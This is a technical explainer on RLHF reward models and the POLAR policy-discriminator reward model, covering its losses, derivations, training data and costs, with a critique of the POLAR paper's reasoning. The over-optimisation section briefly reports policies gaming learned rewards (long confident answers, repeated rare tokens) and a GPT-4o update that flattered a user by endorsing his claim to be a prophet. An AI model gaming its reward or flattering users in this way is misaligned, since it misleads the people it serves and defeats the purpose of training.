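# Reward models trained to tell policies apart, and how their performance scales

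## How reward models are trained and used in RLHF

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that is meant to be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to improve language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one. A newer kind, of which POLAR (2025) is the main example, learns to recognise whether two responses come from the same language model, and its score measures how closely a response resembles a chosen target. Its loss function and training loop come from the older kind, so this section explains the older kind first.

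### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. For a language model, the action is a whole response. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and the model generates text by sampling from this distribution. The model usually receives a single reward for the complete response.

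In a video game, the designer can use the score as the reward, but many other tasks have no such score. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers often have only a description of what they want, and that a badly written reward function invites reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without doing the task. For goals like "give a helpful answer", RLHF fits the reward to people's comparisons instead of having designers write it by hand. Researchers first tried this idea on simulated robots and Atari games.

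### The three steps

Most later work follows OpenAI's version of RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses.

The contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 training prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which gave the starting policy.

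For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine responses from the team's models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, the team took the starting policy, removed the final layer that produces next-word probabilities, and had the network output a single number. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. The team prevented this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch element.

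For the last step, the team used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy generated a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The imitation step produced part of this gain, and training against the reward model added more.

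Developers now seldom run the steps just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which teams keep revising the preference data, the reward model and the test prompts. One reason is that teams need new comparisons as the policy changes. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data works best when the responses come from the policy in training or a closely related model, because each model has its own writing habits.

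### The Bradley–Terry loss

A label records only which of two responses won. To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of item $i$. Only the gap between the scores is left:

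$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let $y_c$ be the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model $r_\theta$ gave to the actual label:

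$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over all labelled pairs.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted chance of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 |

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ (the row for zero), which serves as the baseline. The loss rarely gets near zero on real data, because people disagree. If 73% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the reward model scores A higher by 1. The loss is then 0.313 on labels that favour A and 1.313 on labels that favour B, for an average of about 0.58.

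The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 produce the same loss as scores of 102 and 101. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences. They also lead to the same best policy, because every response to a given prompt gains or loses the same amount. The size of a gap is meaningful, since doubling it changes the predicted probability. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by hand, shifting the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

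*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced POLAR, calls the standard approach "absolute preference modeling". "Absolute" means that the reward model judges a response without comparing it with a target. It does not mean that scores are on a fixed scale, and the loss gives no reason to consider a response that scores 5 on one prompt better than one that scores 3 on another.

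### Optimising the policy without letting it drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to push its score as high as possible. Nearly all RLHF adds a brake. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the starting policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy in training and average $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often produces text that the old one would hardly ever have produced. The coefficient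 $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with scores of 1 and 0, which the reference policy gives equally often. With $\beta = 1$, keeping the reference policy gives a value of 0.50. Always giving the better response raises the reward to 1, but subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.69 leaves 0.31. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time, for a value of 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

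According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

### Best-of-N, preference accuracy and over-optimisation

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The developer draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, though the developer can then fine-tune the policy on the chosen responses. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on their size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the compute best-of-N needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the original policy, so each further step away from that policy takes several times as many samples.

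Preference accuracy is the share of labelled pairs that a reward model ranks in the labelled order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main measure used to evaluate reward models. Guessing scores 50%, and noisy labels keep the top score well below 100%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on the labellers whose judgements they were trained on, while any two of those labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models may still have room to improve, because at that level of agreement a model that always predicted the majority view would score between 73% and 84%, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few toss-ups or spread over all the pairs. Accuracy also ignores how far apart a reward model scores the two responses in a pair. A reward model that put every pair in the right order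 by a margin of 0.01 would have perfect accuracy but a loss of 0.688, barely better than that of a model that scored all responses equally.

Over-optimisation means pushing a policy so far towards a learned reward that true quality stops rising or falls while the reward keeps climbing. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the reward, but the reward was the wrong target. Policies have learned to write long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than short ones, or to repeat rare tokens (word fragments) that happen to raise the score. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and Lambert notes that preference data which overvalues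 a supportive tone can reinforce such behaviour. Measuring over-optimisation requires a stand-in for true quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) follows a common design in which a much larger "gold" reward model supplies the labels in place of people, so that experimenters can see the learned reward diverge from the gold reward. The later section on data and optimisation covers how fast they diverge.

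### The case against preference labels

Dou and colleagues, who propose an alternative, make several criticisms of reward models trained on labelled preferences, some stronger than others. They say that good labels are expensive, annotators apply different standards, the models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and policies learn to exploit the scores.

Human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison in 2026 costs about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor is worth 500,000 dollars. At those prices, a million pairs, roughly what the open training recipe Tülu 3 used, would cost millions of dollars. The same million from an AI judge would cost less than 10,000 dollars, at under a cent each. Cost is therefore a problem mainly where human labels are still worth having. Lambert thinks they often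 are, because human labels are noisy but carry little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but pass their bias on to the policy. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The 72.6% figure reflects disagreement among annotators, which extra modelling cannot remove. A choice between two responses also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to recover that information by adding a term to the training loss that required a larger score gap when the preference was stronger. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing its benefit shrink with scale, which suggests that the lost detail matters little once there is enough data.

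To test whether reward models generalise to new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training labellers to 69.6% on the held-out group, so the models generalised well to new people from the same pool. The experiment is weak evidence about generalisation to new subjects or to responses from a very different policy, which are the cases Dou and colleagues are concerned with.

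Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. If that is right, it also affects a reward model that compares responses with a target. Such a model may be less exploitable, but experiments would have to show that.

### Why rules cannot replace the reward model everywhere

Some tasks need no learned reward. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and give a reward if the check succeeds. Such rule-based verifiers were central to training reasoning models like DeepSeek's R1, and they avoid both the need for preference labels and the inaccuracy of a learned score.

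Rule-based checks fail when nobody can write a rule for what makes a response good. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters but not the quality of the poem. Lambert compares two goldfish poems from different models, and there is no answer key for deciding which is better. Dou and colleagues make the same point about writing and translation in general, where rules become too complicated to specify in advance. Such tasks are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

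Developers have narrowed the gap with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits. It requires the response to include exactly five artefacts and to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Code can count the artefacts, but developers use another language model to judge the intrigue, so the reward again depends on a learned model's assessment of the text.

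## Why telling policies apart can yield a reward

RLHF uses a reward to train a policy, but the calculation can also be reversed. Given a starting policy and the policy that training should reach, a short calculation gives the reward that leads from one to the other. In principle, a developer who can identify a policy worth imitating can therefore derive a reward without any preference labels. POLAR builds on this idea, although the score it learns is less closely tied to the algebra than the POLAR paper suggests.

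### From a reward to its best policy

For a single prompt $x$, the objective with a KL penalty is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$. Rafailov and colleagues find the best policy by moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

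The denominator is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products don't generally add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the earlier example, with scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, $Z$ is $(e+1)/2 \approx 1.86$, which gives the same best policy and value as before.

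Nobody trains a language model by computing this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The formula is useful for reasoning about the goal of training.

### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and can be ignored, which leaves $\beta$ times the log ratio of the target policy to the starting policy.

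Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equally often, the target gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward is $0.1\times\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.047$ for the first response and $0.1\times\ln(0.2/0.5)=-0.092$ for the second. Training the starting policy on these rewards with the same $\beta$ leads back to the target, because the gap of 0.139 makes the first response $e^{0.139/0.1}$, or about 4, times as likely as the second, which is the ratio of 80% to 20%.

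The reward depends as much on the starting policy as on the target, because it measures how much more often the target gives a response than the starting policy does. If the starting policy had given the first response 90% of the time, the same target would imply a reward 0.081 lower for the first response than for the second, even though the target still gives the first response four times as often.

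Yu and colleagues' survey describes the general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour as ill-posed, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually address this by adding a regularising term to the objective, such as the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$ and starting policy, every reward function is equivalent to exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Their proof requires the starting policy to give every response some probability, and no finite reward can bring out a response that the starting policy never produces.

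Language models meet this condition when developers sample from their full distributions. POLAR instead restricted each step of generation to the 50 most likely tokens, and further to the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. Many responses then have a probability of zero, and the ratio between two policies' probabilities for a response can be zero or infinite.

The target must also be the best policy for some reward, a condition that trained models only approximate. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested how much information about rewards can be recovered from trained policies. They trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on different rewards and computed each copy's log ratio to the original model. To approximate a policy for a new reward, they fitted that reward as a weighted sum of the log ratios and combined the existing policies with the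 same weights, without further training. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the combination recovered most of the gain that reinforcement learning would have produced. In one set of 20 policies, though, the log ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Different rewards had changed the model in partly overlapping ways, so a trained policy's log ratio reflects its reward only imprecisely.

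The algebra works for any target policy, including a bad one. For example, it can produce a reward for which the best policy is to insult every user. Whether the reward is useful therefore depends on choosing a good target.

### Estimating the ratio from samples

A developer who can compute both policies' probabilities can take their ratio directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, does this and needs no separate reward model. If the target is a group of people or a commercial model that returns only text, the developer can't compute its probabilities but can use a classifier to estimate the ratio from samples.

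The proof comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained a generator of images against a discriminator that tried to tell its output from real data. Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the target and the starting policy give to a response, and show a classifier equal numbers of samples from each. If it assigns response $y$ a probability $D$ of coming from the target, that response contributes $p(y)\log D + q(y)\log(1-D)$ to the average log-likelihood, up to a constant factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives

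$$D(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The ideal classifier's odds equal the ratio that the reward formula uses. In the example with an even starting policy, the classifier would assign the first response a probability of 0.8/1.3, or 62%, of coming from the target. The odds are therefore 1.6, and $0.1\times\ln 1.6$ is again 0.047. The samples can be unequal in number because, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) shows, this only adds another harmless constant to the log odds.

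The result assumes a classifier that can represent any function and has reached its optimum. Real classifiers come closest to this when the policies overlap. When the policies are easy to tell apart, the loss barely penalizes errors in the ratio. For example, probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to log odds of 6.9 and 9.2, but the losses on a correct label are 0.001 and 0.0001. "Generative Adversarial Nets" describes a related problem early in training, when the generator's output is poor and the discriminator can reject it so confidently that the generator gets almost no training signal.

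An ordinary discriminator works for only one pair of policies, so generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), covered in a later section, keeps retraining its discriminator as the policy changes. POLAR is meant to be a single model that works for any target policy.

### POLAR's pre-training loss

They made the target part of the input. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response that stands for the target, and a candidate response, and returns one number. (The reference response has nothing to do with the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the KL penalty.)

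For each prompt in pre-training, Dou and colleagues pick two language models at random from a large pool. One model writes two responses, $a$ and $a'$, and the other writes one, $b$. With $a$ as the reference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a,a') - r_\theta(x,a,b)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, but the winner is the response from the same policy as the reference, and nobody judges which response is better. Making the labels takes only the compute needed to generate text, so the dataset can grow far beyond what annotators could produce.

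An older result indicates what a perfect model would learn from this loss. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks to pick the true continuation of a recording or an image out of a set of wrong options. With one wrong option, their loss has the same form as POLAR's. They prove that the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more likely an option is in its context than in general, up to a constant. For POLAR that would mean

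$$r(x,a,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x,a)}{p(y\mid x)} + c(x,a).$$

The denominator is the average probability of $y$ across the policies in the pool. The numerator is the same average, but with each policy weighted by how likely it is to have written the reference $a$. The score therefore measures how much more likely the policies that probably wrote $a$ are to write the candidate $y$ than the pool as a whole.

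The proof assumes that the wrong options come from the general distribution regardless of context. POLAR breaks this assumption slightly, because $b$ never comes from the model that generated the reference. POLAR's pool has more than a hundred models, so leaving one out changes little and the formula should be a good approximation. With only two policies, the formula's error is noticeable.

### A toy case with two policies

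In an example made up for this report, policies A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and a prompt has three possible responses. Policy A gives these responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and policy B with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

Let response 1 be the reference. A is seven times as likely as B to write it, so the chance that A is the author is 87.5%. The probability that the same-policy sample is response 1 and the other sample is response 3 is

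$$0.875\times0.7\times0.7 + 0.125\times0.1\times0.1 = 0.43.$$

The probability of the opposite arrangement is $0.875\times0.1\times0.1+0.125\times0.7\times0.7=0.07$. The odds are therefore 0.43 to 0.07, so a perfect judge shown responses 1 and 3 would pick response 1 as the same-policy sample with 86% confidence.

| Candidates, with response 1 as reference | First is the same-policy sample | Second is the same-policy sample | Ideal confidence in the first | Log odds |
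|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 86% | 1.82 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 78% | 1.27 |

POLAR gives each candidate a single score, so the gap between responses 1 and 3 has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. The ideal log odds don't fit this rule, because they are about 1.27 for each of the other two pairs, which add up to 2.55 before rounding, but 1.82 for responses 1 and 3. The scores that minimise the loss are a compromise of about 0.98 for response 1, 0 for response 2 and −0.98 for response 3. They rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between them differ slightly from the ideal log odds.

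Response 2 gets a middling score because both policies give it 20% of the time, so it provides no evidence of which policy produced it. Even if it were the only correct answer of the three, response 1 would still score higher because it is typical of A.

Response 2 is equally uninformative as a reference, because it leaves the two policies equally likely and so all candidates tie. Nearly every capable model answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?" in the same few words, so a perfect answer to it would be a nearly useless reference in pre-training.

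### Characteristic responses and good ones

The pre-training loss rewards responses that are characteristic of a policy, so it favours good responses only where the policies differ in quality. Suppose the target solves a mathematics problem 90% of the time and the pool as a whole only 30% of the time. If the reference identifies the target clearly, a correct answer scores $\ln(0.9/0.3)=1.10$ and a wrong one scores $\ln(0.1/0.7)=-1.95$. The reward model thus learns to favour correct answers without being told which ones are correct. If the pool solves the same problem 88% of the time, the scores shrink to 0.02 and −0.18, and small differences in the policies' wording can outweigh correctness.

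*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can accurately identify which model wrote a text. Shuffling the words barely reduces accuracy, so much of the signal is in word choice alone. Accuracy also stays above 90% after another model rephrases or translates the text, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Models evidently differ in content as well as style, and a discriminator can use either.

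van den Oord and colleagues ran an experiment on speech that suggests what can happen when an easy clue is available. They took the wrong options from other recordings, by the same speaker in one version and by a mixture of speakers in the other. They then tested how well the learned features identified phones, the individual sounds of speech. Accuracy was 64.6% with the same speaker and 57.3% with mixed speakers. A likely explanation is that the network could solve the mixed version partly by recognising voices, and so learned less about the sounds. In POLAR's pre-training, the wrong option always comes from a different "speaker".

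Dou and colleagues deal with this by fine-tuning the model on responses that people have ranked, which the next section describes. The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model had a preference accuracy of 66.3% after pre-training alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning. Measuring each candidate's similarity to the reference with an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model gave 65.5%.

Even the finished 7-billion-parameter model still somewhat favours responses that resemble the reference. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a short sentence with the right answer. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69, and a differently worded sentence with the right answer scores −1.34. A response that spells out the letters before giving the right answer scores −6.48. The reference sentence with the number changed to 2 scores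 −9.52, so the model penalises the error more than the change of wording. But the longer correct answer scores closer to the wrong one than to the copy.

### Does every criterion have an opposite?

Dou and colleagues give a separate argument for leaving human preferences out of pre-training. Any criterion ranks responses, and an opposite criterion often reverses the ranking, as when one user wants brevity and another wants detail. They argue that since nobody can list every criterion, pre-training should favour none and teach a skill that serves them all.

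The premise is logically true. Any ranking can be reversed to give another ranking, so no single ranking can satisfy every possible criterion. The conclusion about pre-training also requires opposite criteria to be about equally likely to matter. That may be true of brevity and detail, but it isn't true of accuracy and inaccuracy, since very few users want a mistranslation or a program that crashes. A reward model that began with a preference for accuracy would therefore have an advantage on almost every task.

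The argument is more convincing as a case for using a reference response. A short reference can indicate that the user wants brevity, and a long one that the user wants detail, so one reward model can serve both users, which is an advantage over a score that depends on the prompt alone. Pre-training still isn't neutral, because the choice of pool determines which differences the reward model learns to detect. If every policy in the pool shares a false belief, stating it doesn't help identify which policy wrote a response, so the training objective doesn't reward learning that the belief is false.

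### From a log ratio to a score for one pair

The main gap in the theory is between the reward formula and POLAR's loss. Dou and colleagues start from the log-ratio reward and average it over responses from the target. Apart from the constant for the prompt, the average is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the target from the starting policy. This step is sound and follows directly from the definition. They then propose training a reward model to measure the divergence between two policies from one response each, and write

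$$D(\pi_\phi,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(\tau,\tau^*\mid x)\big],$$

where $\tau$ comes from the policy in training, $\pi_\phi$, and $\tau^*$ from the target. They present this as a change of approach and don't derive it.

The sign is wrong. $D$ is meant to be a difference, but according to the next lines of the paper, a smaller difference earns a larger reward, and the loss trains the model to give higher scores to responses from the same policy. Reading the score as a similarity corrects the error.

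A deeper problem remains after the change of sign. No fixed score for pairs of single responses can average to a divergence, which is zero for identical policies and positive for different ones. Suppose a score $s(y,y')$ did. Comparing any policy with itself must give an average of zero. For a policy that always gives $y$, this means that $s(y,y)$ is zero. For a policy that gives $y$ and $y'$ equally often, it means that $s(y,y')$ and $s(y',y)$ cancel. The average would then change sign whenever the two policies swapped places, so if A were at a distance of 2 from B, B would be at a distance of −2 from A, but a divergence can't be negative. Adding a constant to turn the distance into a similarity doesn't help, since subtracting the constant brings back the same contradiction.

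In the toy case, suppose the references come from policy A and the scores minimise the loss. A policy identical to A gets an average reward of 0.35, while a policy that always gives response 1 gets 0.59, so an exaggerated version of the target gets a higher reward than the target. The KL penalty limits the exaggeration but doesn't generally cancel it. By the formula for the best policy, training leads back to the target only if the reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the target to that run's starting policy. POLAR doesn't generally meet this condition, because its score approximates a ratio to the average of the pool and the developer chooses $\beta$ separately.

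In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that the whole family of losses introduced by van den Oord and colleagues recovers the density ratio only up to a factor that can vary with the context. For POLAR, the context includes the reference as well as the prompt, so a score of −2 against one reference need not be better than a score of −3 against another. They also show that the value of the loss doesn't measure KL divergence. For two distributions with a KL divergence of 2 bits, their upper bound on the estimate works out to 0.68 bits with one wrong option, as in POLAR, and only 1.93 bits with 63 wrong options.

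Ryu and colleagues found that including some training examples in which none of the options is right determines the unknown factor and makes their divergence estimates much more accurate. But features learned with the corrected loss did not perform better on other tasks. A loss of this kind can evidently teach a network something useful while measuring divergence badly, so we can't judge how well POLAR's rewards work in training from the flaws in its derivation alone.

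## How POLAR is built and used

Dou and colleagues trained POLAR in two stages. The reward model first learned to recognise responses from the same policy, using up to 3.6 trillion tokens of machine-written text. It then learned from 150,000 human rankings which differences between responses matter to people. Training a policy with POLAR requires a reference response for every prompt, and the policy's reward is higher the better its response matches it.

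### The pre-training corpus

The corpus starts from documents of the kind used to train language models. The team used an opening passage of 1 to 1,024 tokens from each document as a prompt. Two policies drawn at random for each prompt then continued it, the first twice and the second once, in up to 4,096 tokens each time. The pre-training loss compares these three responses.

When the opening passage is a single token, a continuation could be about anything, so two texts by the same policy may have little in common beyond style and the subjects it tends to write about. But if the passage is 1,000 tokens of a chemistry article, all three continuations will probably be about chemistry, and the reward model has to detect finer differences.

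The pool held 184 policies. Fifty-three were base models, which only continue text, and 53 were chat models, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions. These models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. The other 78 policies were snapshots of a single base model, InternLM3-8B, saved at different points in its training. If the team drew base policies with equal probability, about 35% of the pairs were two snapshots of this model. Policies in such pairs are probably among the hardest to tell apart, especially when the snapshots are close together. The snapshots also give this model a large weight in the pool average, which the ideal score uses as the baseline for a response.

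The chat models, which answered instructions, produced only 0.04 trillion of the 3.6 trillion pre-training tokens, or about 1%. Almost all of the pre-training data therefore comes from base models continuing documents, although developers use POLAR to judge answers to requests.

Some policies got stuck repeating the same passage. The team shortened the repetition but left enough to show this tendency, which helps identify the policy. They also cut unfinished endings from texts that had hit the length limit.

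Even if every text had reached its maximum length, 3.6 trillion tokens would make about 290 million sets of three, nearly 2,000 times the number of human rankings in the fine-tuning data.

### Why the sampling temperature matters

A language model generates text by drawing each token from a probability distribution, and the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities become.

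Suppose two policies choose between the same two words. The first policy gives the more likely word a probability of 80%, and the second gives it 60%. At a temperature of 1, they differ by 20 percentage points. At 0.1, the first policy picks that word nearly always and the second 98% of the time, so their texts look almost the same. At 2, the figures are 67% and 55%, a difference of 12 points, and both policies often write words they would normally avoid.

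Dou and colleagues found that low temperatures gave too little contrast between policies, while high ones distorted the policies' characteristic behaviour. They settled on a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the relative probabilities of the tokens unchanged, along with the cut-offs for unlikely tokens described in the previous section. They don't report how much worse the other settings were.

### The network and its training cost

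Like other reward models, POLAR is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score. Its input is one sequence containing the prompt, the reference and the candidate, separated by special tokens. The sequence ends with a reward token, and the final layer computes the score from the network's internal state at that token.

POLAR reads the reference and the candidate together, so it can compare them in detail. An embedding model compresses each text separately into a list of numbers, and a formula then compares the lists. A changed digit may barely alter an embedding, but POLAR can compare the digit in the candidate directly with the one in the reference. The architecture doesn't guarantee the same score if the reference and the candidate are swapped.

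The team initialised POLAR from InternLM2.5, a family of open language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where part of the team works. The starting model for POLAR-7B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The team chose the learning rate and batch size by extrapolating from trial runs on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

| | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|
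| Pre-training tokens | 0.94 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Nvidia H800 GPUs | 320 | 912 |
| Hours | 57 | 175 |
| Pre-training GPU-hours | 18,240 | 159,600 |
| Fine-tuning GPU-hours | about 4 | about 8 |

The larger model has 3.9 times as many parameters and was trained on 3.8 times as many tokens, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Pre-training the larger model took 8.75 times as many GPU-hours.

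These figures leave out the compute used to generate the corpus. Dou and colleagues do not report it, but it can be roughly estimated. The base policies average about 12 billion parameters, counting each snapshot separately. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes about 6. If the team used all the base policies equally, generating 3.6 trillion tokens took a little over half as many operations as training POLAR-7B on them. The ratio could be higher in GPU-hours, because GPUs usually run less efficiently when they generate text.

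### Fine-tuning on human rankings

The fine-tuning data consists of 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that company staff ranked from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and the rest from users of online chat services. The public datasets supplied two responses per prompt, and the team added a third from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.

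Let $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ be the best, middle and worst responses. The best one serves as the reference, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) - r_\theta(x,y_1,y_3)\big).$$

The formula is the same as in pre-training, but a human ranking now determines which candidate should score higher. The network can't learn from pre-training alone which of a policy's habits matter. If a policy answers a question correctly once and wrongly once, pre-training counts the two answers as a match. Training on the rankings corrects this by giving more weight to the differences that annotators care about.

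Dou and colleagues describe the three responses as samples from a single policy, which human judgement then separates as if they came from different policies. This contradicts their description of the data, in which the third response to each public prompt came from a newly chosen model. The loss works in either case because it uses only the ranking of the responses.

During fine-tuning, the reference is always the best of the three responses, so the training data never include a candidate that people preferred to it. The network learns to rank responses that are worse than the reference, but fine-tuning doesn't teach it to recognise a better one.

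From a ranking of three responses, POLAR learns only that the middle one beats the worst, while an ordinary reward model could learn from all three pairs.

The POLAR paper claims that its model needs far fewer labels than competitors, comparing its 150,000 examples with about 15 million for WorldPM-72B and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. Elsewhere, however, the paper says that Skywork-Reward-8B trained on 80,000 preference pairs, about half as many as POLAR. WorldPM-72B did train on 15 million pairs, but they came from public forums, so nobody had to pay annotators to label them. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that POLAR saves much on labelling. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, 150,000 rankings would cost at least 150,000 dollars.

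### Scoring a policy during training

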